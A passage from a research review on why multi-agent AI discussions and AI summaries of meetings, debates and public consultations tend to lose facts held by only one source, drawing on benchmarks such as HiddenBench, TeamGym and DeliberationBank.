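| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% | 6.4 points | 27% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% | 19.7 points | 19% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.6 points | 14% |

Much of the decline would be expected even if agents in large groups shared their facts as readily as agents in small ones, because each added agent holds another fact the group needs. Groups of seven did worse than predicted, but they had only five tasks, and groups of six did better than predicted. Another benchmark, *SILO-BENCH* (2026), found a similar collapse at a larger scale. Its agents communicated actively but failed to combine what they exchanged, and groups of more than 50 solved none of the hardest tasks.

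A designer may not need to know whether the cause is arithmetic or the agents' behaviour. If a system gives each of seven agents a different file and the answer depends on all seven, a small chance of omitting the information in each file becomes a much larger chance of omitting information from at least one.

### Instructions and dissent

Telling agents to be cooperative or to reason step by step made no difference. Instructions about the information itself worked better.

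| Instruction to GPT-4.1 agents | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 23.3% |
| Be cooperative, or very cooperative | 20.0% and 24.2% |
| Reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Other agents may have different information | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% |

So part of the failure comes from agents not knowing that the other agents have read something different. Even when they were told to share everything, the agents closed only about half of the gap to full information. The limit on message length may be part of the reason, since an agent in the evacuation task has eight facts, which are hard to fit into one or two sentences.

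*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that message length matters. Its tasks come from real contracts, court cases, company filings, medical papers and software, and each requires every fact in a small set. On 53 legal tasks, raising the limit on each message from 32 tokens (about two dozen words) to 128 increased the success rate of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, from 55.3% to 78.6%. A 256-token limit brought no further gain.

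Li and colleagues also told some agents in groups of four to disagree with the others, which is similar to remedies psychologists have tried on people. The results varied widely across the five models.

| Model | No dissenters | Best result | Dissenters in the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 58.3% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 36.1% | 2 or 3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 88.9% | 0 |
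| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 77.8% | 3 |

One dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Dissent seems to help a group that would otherwise agree too soon and to disrupt one that was already exchanging its facts. It also doesn't guarantee that agents share their facts, because an agent can object to East Town without mentioning the truck. The "best" column overstates the benefit of dissent, since it picks the highest of several noisy results for each model.

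### Forced disclosure and the AI secretary

A wrong vote could mean that no agent stated a fact, or that one agent stated it and the others failed to use it. Li and colleagues separated these possibilities in two experiments with two models on 18 tasks, the three handwritten ones and 15 drawn at random.

In the first experiment, a program added everything an agent knew to the agent's opening message, so the agents could not leave anything out. They still had to work out what the combined facts meant. In the second experiment, agents spoke as usual, and after each round an additional agent, the "secretary", summarized what they had said.

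| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forcing agents to disclose their facts almost eliminated the failure. Because every fact was then stated, the remaining losses came from forgetting or ignoring facts, and they were only a few percent in these tasks. This is strong evidence that the main problem is agents not stating the facts they hold.

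The secretary is closer to the AI note-takers people use, and it can repeat only what somebody has said. This limits how much it can help GPT-4.1, whose agents often leave out a needed fact. The improvement for Gemini-2.5-Flash is harder to explain. Its agents may have stated most of the facts and then overlooked them, which a running summary would fix. Or the summaries may have shown the agents what was missing and led them to add it. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but in either case a summary made during a discussion can help more than one written afterwards.

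The starting scores are oddly low. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark but only 17.3% on these 18 tasks, a much bigger gap than random task selection would normally produce. Comparisons between conditions on the same 18 tasks should still be sound, but the percentages may not apply to the other 47 tasks.

A milder procedure worked almost as well as forced disclosure. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The agents were not told that their information differed. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

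The agents must have chosen their facts well, because this procedure lets each state at most four. If each agent in the evacuation task picked four of its eight facts at random, it would state its unique fact half the time, and three agents would all state theirs one time in eight. Even with five facts each, all three would state theirs only about half the time. The request to argue against the front-runner probably helped, since the unique facts count against the decoy.

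### Why agents leave facts out

Some of the human causes clearly don't apply to the agents, which have their facts in front of them whenever they speak and have no reputation to protect or private stake in an option. A first preference also seems to affect them less than it affects people. Most people who chose early in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment were still wrong after reading every fact, while GPT-4.1 agents that were forced to disclose their facts were wrong only 7% of the time. The design may explain part of this difference. An agent's prompt during the discussion contains its facts and the earlier messages but not its own first vote, so it has no recorded choice to defend.

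The sampling explanation does apply, because agents that write only a sentence or two at a time leave out some of what they know.

Groups of AI agents can also agree too early, even though no agent is socially rewarded for agreeing or worries about how it looks. Li and colleagues report that weaker groups settled quickly, with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town". Agents in the best groups noticed when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew. Training may have made models agreeable, or they may continue a conversation in the direction it is already going, but these experiments don't show which.

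A coordinator's questions can also keep facts out of the discussion. Park and colleagues studied teams in which a coordinating agent chooses which agent speaks and asks it a question. In some finance tasks, one member held all but one of the necessary facts. That member nearly always got a turn, but the coordinator often asked about only part of what it knew, and it answered only what was asked. Teams without a coordinator, whose members took turns addressing the whole problem, did 31.4 points better in these tasks, compared with 17.8 points better when each member held one fact. The extra advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the coordinator's question with a plain invitation to contribute.

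Requiring agents to share everything may not always help. In 44 tax tasks, Park and colleagues gave long source documents to team members who held none of the necessary facts. When those members posted messages about what they had read, the team's success rate was 21.2%. It rose to 68.9% when the researchers deleted these messages and had the model decide again. Forced disclosure works well in HiddenBench because each group has only about a dozen short facts. With long files, the same rule could make a unique fact hard to find among material that nobody needs.

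### Models released in 2026

The 15 models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench on two newer models from DeepSeek.

| Model | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.2% | 38.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% |

Both models score 52 points lower after discussion than with full information, about the same as the 51-point average gap in the original study. The newer models solve the tasks well when they have all the facts, but that hasn't made them much better at pooling facts. Mistral-24B, a far smaller model, scored 46.7% after discussion in the same tests. There seem to be no published HiddenBench results for the leading American models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Gemini-2.5-Pro did much better than its contemporaries, so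 these late-2026 models may fail less often than DeepSeek's.

TeamGym also tests more recent models, including GPT-5.5, and finds a smaller loss. Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, dividing the necessary facts among several agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 points compared with giving them all to one model. The rate fell another 19.9 points when agents first had to find their facts in the source documents. TeamGym's tasks have no decoy, so an agent with partial information usually has an incomplete answer rather than a wrong one that looks right. This may explain the smaller loss, though the models and the way the agents communicate also differ.

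Babu and colleagues also tested a controller that directs the discussion but holds no facts. Each agent regularly reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to choose the next step, such as challenging the leading answer, asking for a new fact, or calling on whoever has spoken least. A version with simple fixed rules raised average accuracy across 15 models from 28.5% to 84.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every task right. Removing the requests that ask quiet agents for facts lowered accuracy more than removing any other type of request. So the newest models tested will state what they know if prompted.

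### When dividing the evidence helps

Some designers divide information among agents on purpose. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had groups of three agents estimate the probability of real events, such as whether two politicians would meet by a certain date. Each question came with up to 20 documents. All three agents read the half that a search program ranked most relevant, and the researchers gave each remaining document to only one agent. Each agent made a forecast, exchanged arguments with the others and forecast again, and the system averaged their final answers.

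The researchers evaluated forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

| | 250 questions from Polymarket | 231 questions from FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Divided evidence | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Identical evidence, ordinary debate | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Always forecasting the average rate of "yes" | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

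Although the groups with identical evidence had read everything, they did worse than the groups with divided evidence. They also did worse than a program that gave every question the same probability.

The explanation is that averaging only helps when forecasters make different mistakes. In a simple version of the researchers' model, an agent's error is

error = ρ × (error from shared documents) + (1 − ρ) × (error from its own documents)

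where ρ is the weight of the shared documents. If ρ is 1, all three agents make the same error and the average is no better than a single forecast. If ρ is 0.5, and the two kinds of error are equally variable and independent, the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.5. Averaging three such forecasts removes a third of the variance. The behaviour of the agents broadly fits this. In groups with identical evidence, disagreement fell by about three quarters after one exchange, while groups with divided evidence kept more of their differences.

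One question was whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would meet by 30 November 2025. Two agents had read about their August summit and put the probability at 97%. The third had documents that described the summit as over, with no new meeting planned, and put it at 3%. After the exchange, the first two checked the dates and dropped to 7% and 8%. No meeting took place. Information that one agent had read changed the forecasts of a confident majority, which often fails to happen in HiddenBench groups.

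The results are compatible because the forecasting system removes most of the obstacles. Its questions have no built-in decoy. The agents learn that the others saw partly different evidence, and they have to cite a document for each claim. Once an agent cites a private document, the system copies the whole text to the others, so the fact can't be lost in a poor paraphrase. The most relevant documents are also shared from the start, so a group can often do well without any fact that only one agent holds.

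It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from dividing the evidence. In ordinary debate, agents see each other's probabilities, which may make their forecasts converge. When agents with identical evidence exchanged only arguments and citations, their score on the Polymarket questions improved to 0.1649, almost the same as with divided evidence. Their score on FutureX was 0.2426, so dividing the evidence did seem to help there. When the researchers corrected every method's forecasts for overconfidence with the same formula, divided evidence still scored better than ordinary debate on both sets of questions, but the difference was no longer statistically significant on either.

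## How a summary loses a point that only one source made

Suppose the accountant on the clinic committee does mention the landlord's offer to pay for a lift, but only once, halfway through an hour of talk. Anyone who reads only the notes will miss the offer if the program that writes them leaves it out. In the transcript, a fact that only one person knows looks like any other remark that one person made once.

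Leaving out a remark isn't always a mistake. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system for checking AI summaries of hospital records. Whether a sentence belongs in the summary is assessed separately from whether it appears there, and only a sentence that belongs but is missing counts as an omission. The first assessment is based on an estimate of how likely a clinician would be to include the sentence. That is reasonable for hospital notes, but a similar standard would work badly for a hidden profile, because people tend to neglect the facts that matter there.

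### What models cut first

A summarizer with a length limit has to leave things out. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) used such limits to find out what models cut first. It had 13 models summarize four kinds of text in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checked which questions about the text each summary could still answer. One collection contained 90 meeting transcripts averaging 10,837 words, so even a 200-word summary had only about one word for every 54 in the transcript.

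When a model summarized the same meeting five times, its summaries mostly included the same claims, with agreement of about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who suspects that a summary is missing something will therefore mostly get the same omissions by running the model again.

The models' choices matched human judgment less well. Their average correlation with experts' ratings of importance was 0.24, compared with 0.60 between experts who rated meetings. The models' own ratings of importance didn't reliably predict what they put in their summaries either, with an average correlation of only 0.33.

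### Repetition as a sign of importance

Before language models, many summarization methods selected content by how often its words occurred or how central it was to the text. Such methods would rank a car park that three people discuss above a lift that one person mentions. Some newer systems also treat repetition as a sign of importance. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) describes a meeting summarizer that extracts facts from a transcript, scores each from 1 to 10 for relevance and keeps about 40% of them. It then merges overlapping facts, partly to capture the emphasis that repetition conveys.

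Scoring comes before merging, so a repeated fact also gets several chances to pass. If each statement had an independent 40% chance of passing, a fact that three people stated would pass 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The real advantage is probably smaller, since the model should give similar statements similar scores.

It is less clear that language models favour repeated points without being designed to. The closest test is in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), where Jaaouine and King gave six models the abstracts of eight papers on yeast, sometimes with one or two sentences repeated at the end. They measured how closely each summary matched the two most important sentences, or the single most important one.

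| What the researchers repeated | Match with the key sentence | Match with the two key sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| The key sentence or sentences | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| The same number of other sentences, chosen at random | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Repeating the key sentences helped those sentences less than repeating other sentences did. If repetition had marked a sentence as important, the opposite should have happened. Perhaps any repetition made the models copy more of the abstract. However, the abstracts had at most 228 words and the summaries could run to about 225, so the models had to leave out very little, unlike a meeting summarizer, which has to leave out nearly everything.

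Repetition can also affect how a model rates a statement, but the effect differs between models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), a study of simulated social media, GPT-5-nano did not rate repeated statements as truer or more important than new ones. Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly truer but lower on other qualities. Both models are small, and they rated statements rather than summarizing them.

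No published experiment seems to keep a fact's content fixed, vary how many people state it, and check whether a summary in a model's own words still includes it. The gaps that Imel and colleagues measured came from mechanical selection rules. The experiment would also have to keep the wording fixed, because *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing* (2024) found that rewording an article changed which sentences the summaries drew on. Until someone runs that experiment, studies can show that summaries cover some sources, positions and speakers better than others, but not that models drop a fact because only one person stated it.

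### The position of the only mention

Single mentions would be at a disadvantage even if models ignored repetition, because models use some parts of a text less than others. Suppose a summary includes a remark with probability 0.6 if it comes at the start of a meeting, 0.3 in the middle and 0.5 at the end. The landlord's offer, mentioned once in the middle, has a 30% chance of being included. If people mention the car park once in each part, and the chances are independent, the summary includes at least one of those mentions 86% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5).

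*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested whether the order of articles affects their summary. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each at most 1,600 words long, in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 points on a measure called BERTScore. The effect was modest, with position explaining 4% to 7% of the variation in these scores. Position had no significant effect on how much wording the summary shared with an article or on factual consistency.

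With more material, how a source's position affects its coverage depends on the model. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models summarize ten news articles at a time. GPT-4o covered the first articles best and Llama 3.1 covered the last ones best, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet covered the middle ones slightly less well.

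This matters for unique facts because people tend to raise them late in a discussion. A model that relies on the opening would lose more of them, while one that relies on the ending might favour them. Switching models could therefore change a committee's retention gap, even though neither model uses information about who knew what.

### Speakers missing from parliamentary debates

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on who gets left out. The researchers had five models summarize 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. A separate model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution as reported in each summary. The researchers compared these reconstructions with the original speeches, again using BERTScore. Three people checked a sample of 30 reconstructions and judged 96%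 of them accurate.

The researchers scored each speaker separately because a score for the whole summary can hide an omission. In their toy example, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. A summary that left Ringo out scored 0.71 as a whole, while an accurate paraphrase of all three speakers scored 0.62. With speaker-by-speaker scoring, the paraphrase scored higher, 0.56 to 0.51.

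When the models summarized a whole debate at once, they generally covered the middle speakers poorly. The researchers' fitted curve for Claude Sonnet 4 gives a score of 0.46 for a speech at the very start, 0.17 in the middle and 0.22 at the end. GPT-5 was much more even, at 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, covered the last speakers best and left out many of the middle ones entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order, and it lowered GPT-5's scores.

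Language and party mattered too, though language mattered less than speaking order. The models represented speakers less faithfully if their language had less text online, even when working from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations often went through a third language, so some content may have been lost before any model read it. The Claude models reported more of what left-of-centre politicians said than of what others did. They mainly left out more of the other parties' speeches and didn't misrepresent them more often.

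A speaker's score is still an imperfect measure of whether the summary keeps facts that only one speaker had. If ten speakers make the same argument and the summary names two of them, the other eight score badly but readers lose no information. A speaker can also score well overall while the summary drops the one figure that only that speaker had.

### Summarizing in layers

Long texts often don't fit in one pass, so many systems summarize parts of the text and then summarize the summaries. Each round can cut a point. If a point survives each round with probability 0.7, it survives three rounds with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. A point that three people made has three chances to survive, as long as the program keeps their contributions separate and each mention survives independently.

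| Rounds of summarizing | Point from one contributor survives | Point from three contributors survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

After one round, the repeated point is 1.4 times as likely to survive as the point made only once, and after three rounds it is 2.1 times as likely. Merging the three mentions after the first round would reduce the repeated point's chance of surviving all three rounds to 0.48, because it would then have only one chance in each later round.

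In a first round that handles one contributor at a time, the program has no information about which points other people repeated. At that stage, only a difference in content could lead it to treat the lift and the car park differently. A preference for repeated points can arise only when the program combines the contributions.

The calculation assumes that every round is equally likely to lose a point, but a short text is easier to summarize than a long one. Two rounds that each keep 80% of the points keep 64% overall, which is more than a single round that keeps half. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on the parliamentary debates. In the two-round version, a model summarized each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal, plus a few quotations) and then combined the results. The three-round version added a step in between, in which the model summarized all the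 issues together, then all the positions, and so on. The scores below are calculated from the researchers' fitted curves.

| Model | One round: first / middle / last speaker | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
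| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

Three rounds of summarizing gave the middle speakers more representation in every model and mostly reduced the differences between speaking positions. In the larger models, the middle speakers' gain came partly from the first speakers. Two rounds helped much less in the Claude models, and greatly increased the last speakers' advantage in Phi-4 and Gemma 3. The researchers conclude that layered summarizing consistently reduces the bias, but their figures support this only for three rounds.

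Layering may work here because of the fixed headings. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which layering improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, and harmed summaries of everything else. Their scores also apply to whole speeches, so a summary could score higher by reporting more of each middle speaker's main position and still drop a detail that only one speaker gave.

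### Selecting points for variety

Another approach is to have a separate program, not the model that writes the summary, choose the content. Padmakumar and colleagues built a system in which a model first breaks each article into short statements. A separate program then chooses a varied subset, and the model writes the summary from it.

The program uses a determinantal point process, a statistical method that makes a subset less likely the more its members resemble each other. The probability of choosing a subset S is

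P(S) ∝ det(L_S)

where L is a table of the similarity between every pair of statements, L_S is the part of the table for the statements in S, and det is the determinant, a single number calculated from that part. For two statements with similarity s, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the determinant is 1 − s². Two remarks about the car park with a similarity of 0.9 get a value of 0.19. A remark about the car park and one about the lift, with a similarity of 0.2, get 0.96, so the program is about five times as likely to choose that pair.

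The researchers tested the system on 245 news stories, with ten articles on each. GPT-4o wrote ten questions about each article, and each summary's score was the share of these questions it answered correctly.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the articles directly | 27% | 48% | 42% | 22% |
| Summarize all the extracted statements | 26% | 46% | 41% | 24% |
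| GPT-4o selects statements first | 38% | 54% | 51% | 31% |
| The program selects varied statements first | 38% | 55% | 55% | 32% |

Most of the improvement came from making selection a separate step. Selecting for variety added at most three points over having GPT-4o select. The summaries weren't significantly longer with the new method, except possibly Claude's, whose length varied between methods. These models are now old, and newer ones may cover more even when they summarize directly.

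The study also contains a hint that summaries may lose points that come from a single source. The directly written summaries answered 2 to 7 percentage points more of the questions from the original benchmark, which several articles address, than of the questions written from one article. A bias against single sources would produce this difference, but it could also arise because GPT-4o asked about smaller details when it wrote the single-article questions. The articles also often give different answers to the original questions, so several articles that address a question may not contain the same fact.

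Selecting for variety reduces the advantage of repetition without removing it. In the simplest case, where copies of a fact are identical and different facts are unrelated, the formula selects a fact stated n times with probability n/(n + 1). A fact that one person stated is therefore included 50% of the time, and one that three people stated is included 75% of the time. If the program instead tossed a coin for each statement, the figures would be 50% and 87.5%. The variety rule keeps the car park from appearing three times in the notes, but having three mentions still makes it more likely to be included. Merging duplicates before the selection would make the chances equal.

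A program that selects for variety would also be likely to keep a trivial point, such as a complaint about the biscuits, because it resembles nothing else in the committee's discussion. Padmakumar and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each similarity score by the relevance of both statements to what the reader wants to know. When they tested GPT-4o on questions relevant to a particular reader, the share it answered rose from 64% with direct summaries to 70% with this method. The method depends on judging relevance correctly, which is difficult in a hidden profile, where a fact may seem unimportant until it is considered alongside another. A similar selection method also improved GPT-3.5's summaries of government reports and legal documents, according to *Diversity Enhances an LLM's Performance in RAG and Long-context Task* (2025).

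### Meeting notes and group memory

Notes can include a fact but misreport who said it or how certain it was. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) lists errors in AI meeting assistants, including crediting a statement to the wrong person and reporting a tentative idea as a firm decision. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) adds a category for summaries that present a speaker's claim as established fact. For example, if the notes record that Mill Road's landlord will pay for a lift but don't name a source, readers can't tell that only the accountant said so. If the notes credit the surveyor, the committee will ask the wrong person for details.

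The problem grows when an assistant serves a team for months. Many assistants have a memory system that condenses old messages into short notes and searches the notes when someone asks a question. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems on artificial workplace conversations among many people. The best system answered 46.0% of questions correctly. A plain keyword search of the original messages scored 43.2%, beating the other four. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a simpler system had got wrong, but the comparison suggests that condensing the messages often did more harm than good.

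The systems usually failed because they didn't find the message containing the answer, which happened on 41% to 79% of the questions, depending on the system. When they found the message, they got the answer wrong much less often. According to Yang and colleagues, the memory systems were built for a single user. They tend to lose track of who said what, and when two statements conflict they may overwrite the older one, although in a group both may be true of different people. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) likewise warns that condensing a group chat doesn't necessarily preserve who wrote each message. Keyword search has an advantage with isolated remarks because it gives more weight to rare words. If only one message in six months mentions a lift, a search for "lift" will find it.

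Newer agents that search the original records do far better than memory systems. In *EvoGroup*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. OpenAI's agent Codex, which can open and search files, scored 76.5%, while the best memory system scored 42.7%. They also used a benchmark from *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has about a million tokens of conversation per project. With GPT-5.5, the best memory system scored 62%, the model itself scored 66% when given the full conversation, and Codex scored 86%. Condensing the record is therefore only part of the problem, since a model can also overlook facts in the complete text unless it searches for them.

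None of these tests compares facts that one person stated with facts that several people stated. Each test also supplies the question to be answered. An agent that can search the transcript will find the landlord's offer if someone asks who would pay for a lift at Mill Road, but a committee member who has read only the notes may have no reason to ask.

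## AI summaries of public opinion and government consultations

Suppose a city council asks the public whether the clinic should move to Mill Road or Park Street, and 5,000 people reply. One of them is a builder who knows that Mill Road's landlord will pay for a lift. The councillors will probably read a list of themes or a short summary from an AI system instead of all 5,000 replies. They will learn about the lift only if the list or summary includes it alongside thousands of people's opinions about parking and rent.

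Most studies of AI summaries of public opinion and consultations test minority views rather than unique facts. Their results are still indirect evidence about unique facts, because both appear in only a few replies. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI could help very large groups deliberate, partly by summarizing thousands of contributions. They warn that minority perspectives are difficult to preserve because AI summaries often underrepresent them.

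### Unusual opinions in DeliberationBank

DeliberationBank is a dataset for testing AI summaries of public opinion. It contains answers from 3,000 people in the United States, who each responded to one of ten questions. Five were yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, and five were open questions, such as how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers who built the dataset had 18 models summarize 10 to 300 answers at a time.

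Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary. They rated how well it reflected their perspective ("representativeness"), how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

People could not rate every summary from the standpoint of every contributor, so the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and gives four scores between 0 and 1. Its scores for representativeness had a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings, so they explain about a quarter of the variation. GPT-5 reached only 0.42, even when given five examples. DeliberationJudge's rank correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on two questions outside the original ten.

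The 18 models scored similarly. The best (GPT-5-Mini) averaged 0.62 across the four scores, and the worst (Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model) averaged 0.55. Scores rose with the number of opinions the models received, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minorities, the researchers collected about 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, whether tariffs would help the US economy and how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways. One was to ask the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. The other was to have a program compare the opinions' meanings. The program represented each opinion as a point, with similar opinions close together, and calculated

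outlier score = (average density around the 20 nearest opinions) ÷ (density around the opinion itself)

A score above 1 means that an opinion has fewer close neighbours than the opinions near it. For tariffs, the program calculated scores separately for supporters, opponents and neutral writers, and counted the highest-scoring 10% in each group as outliers. An outlier could therefore support tariffs, as many others did, but for an unusual reason.

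The table shows how much lower the minority opinions scored for representativeness than the rest.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Writers who said they differed from most people | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Outliers in meaning | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Opinions chosen at random, as a control | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The researchers repeated the outlier test on all ten original questions. The gap averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random selections, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040.

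The random control shows that the gap doesn't come from comparing a small group with a large one, but it doesn't show that the models treated unusual opinions unfairly. The program picked those opinions because they differed from the others, so any summary of what most people wrote would fit them less well, even if a careful person wrote it. A comparison with human summaries would show how much of the gap is avoidable. DeliberationJudge could also be worse at recognizing unusual arguments in a summary, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

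The two methods picked out mostly different opinions. The number of opinions in both groups, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI. For tariffs, the published rates imply that about 110 people said they were in the minority, the program found 108 outliers, and 18 opinions were in both groups. Chance would produce an overlap of about 12. So people who feel they are in the minority are only slightly more likely than others to write something unusual. One person who felt in the minority wrote that it was too early to judge the tariffs, as many others had. One person whose opinion was an outlier used AI to help brew kombucha and did not feel in the minority at all.

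Asking people whether they are in the minority would therefore be a poor way to find unique facts. The builder cannot know whether other residents have heard about the lift. The outlier method is closer to what a council would need, but it selects the kombucha brewer as readily as the builder.

### Whether gaps of this size matter

The largest gap, 0.08, is slightly larger than the difference in average score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The comparison is inexact because the gap covers only representativeness while the average covers all four scores, but it suggests that the largest gap is worth correcting. The usual gap, 0.03 to 0.04, is about half as large.

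The same average could also result from summaries representing every unusual opinion slightly less well, or from representing most of them perfectly and omitting a few. For example, if leaving out an opinion lowers its score by 0.4, omitting one outlier in ten would by itself produce a gap of 0.04. Either outcome might be tolerable for a minority view, since officials would still learn that some people disagree. Omitting a unique fact is much worse, because nobody else's reply contains it.

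The order of the opinions could matter too, as it did for speeches in the European Parliament. The DeliberationBank paper mentions order bias as a risk, but when GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model summarized 500 or 1,000 comments, a comment's position did not consistently predict how well the summary represented it. One reason may be that people repeat each other, so a comment in the middle of the list can score well because the summary took the same point from somebody else. Nobody else made the builder's point, and an average over all comments would hardly change if the models did neglect such isolated points in the middle.

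### How the British tools find themes

Two British government tools produce lists of themes instead of a written summary. The Department for Transport developed one with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI, and had used it on about 200,000 replies by the time of the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The other is Consult, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

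CAT, which uses Google's Gemini models, shuffles the replies, divides them into batches and has a model list the themes in each batch. It repeats this several times with the replies in a different order, and then merges similar themes. It also lists "golden insights", which are themes that only a few people may have mentioned but that are highly relevant to policy. Officials read a random sample of replies and then add, remove or reword themes. Finally, several models label every reply with the themes it contains, and CAT assigns a theme only if a majority of the models agree.

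Majority voting could be bad for rare points, but it comes late in this process. If three models each independently detect a theme in a reply with probability r, a majority detects it with probability 3r² − 2r³. Voting therefore raises the chance of detecting an obvious theme from 90% to 97%, but lowers the chance of detecting a theme the models usually miss from 30% to 22%. The repeated passes at the start help rare points, because a point can get onto the list if any pass finds it. Five independent passes, each with a 30% chance of finding a point, would together find it 83% of the time. In practice, the passes probably miss many of the same points, and the merging step can still remove what they find.

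Consult also merges themes into what DSIT calls a "much smaller master list". In an evaluation for the Scottish Government, this merging seems to have removed points that people wanted to keep. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, had policy staff check how the tool labelled replies to a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Staff used the label "Other", for a point that no theme covered, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where staff added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", which means Consult had recorded no reason where staff found one.

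Staff sometimes used "Other" by mistake or to mark a negative reply, so not all of the 793 labels indicate a missing theme. When staff went back to the replies labelled "Other", they often found that a longer list of themes, from before the final merging step, had covered the point. They also thought they had changed the tool's themes too much, so some of the loss may have come from human editing.

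### What the tests measured

In one of its two tests of CAT, a blind test, the Department for Transport had people and CAT separately analyse the same replies to 11 questions. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, a recall of 75%. Recall ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. Half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human lists. Some of those may have been errors, but others may have been real points that the human analysts missed or thought too minor to list.

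The other test used 32 questions from live consultations. Officials started with CAT's themes, read a sample of replies and corrected the list. CAT had already found 90% of the themes on the final list. This figure is probably too high because officials who start with a list tend to accept it, though the models also improved between consultations.

The blind test did not separate rare themes from common ones, so it did not measure recall for golden insights. The department measured this in the live test, where recall again averaged 90%.

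| Consultation | Replies per question | Golden insights per question | Recall of golden insights |
|---|---|---|---|
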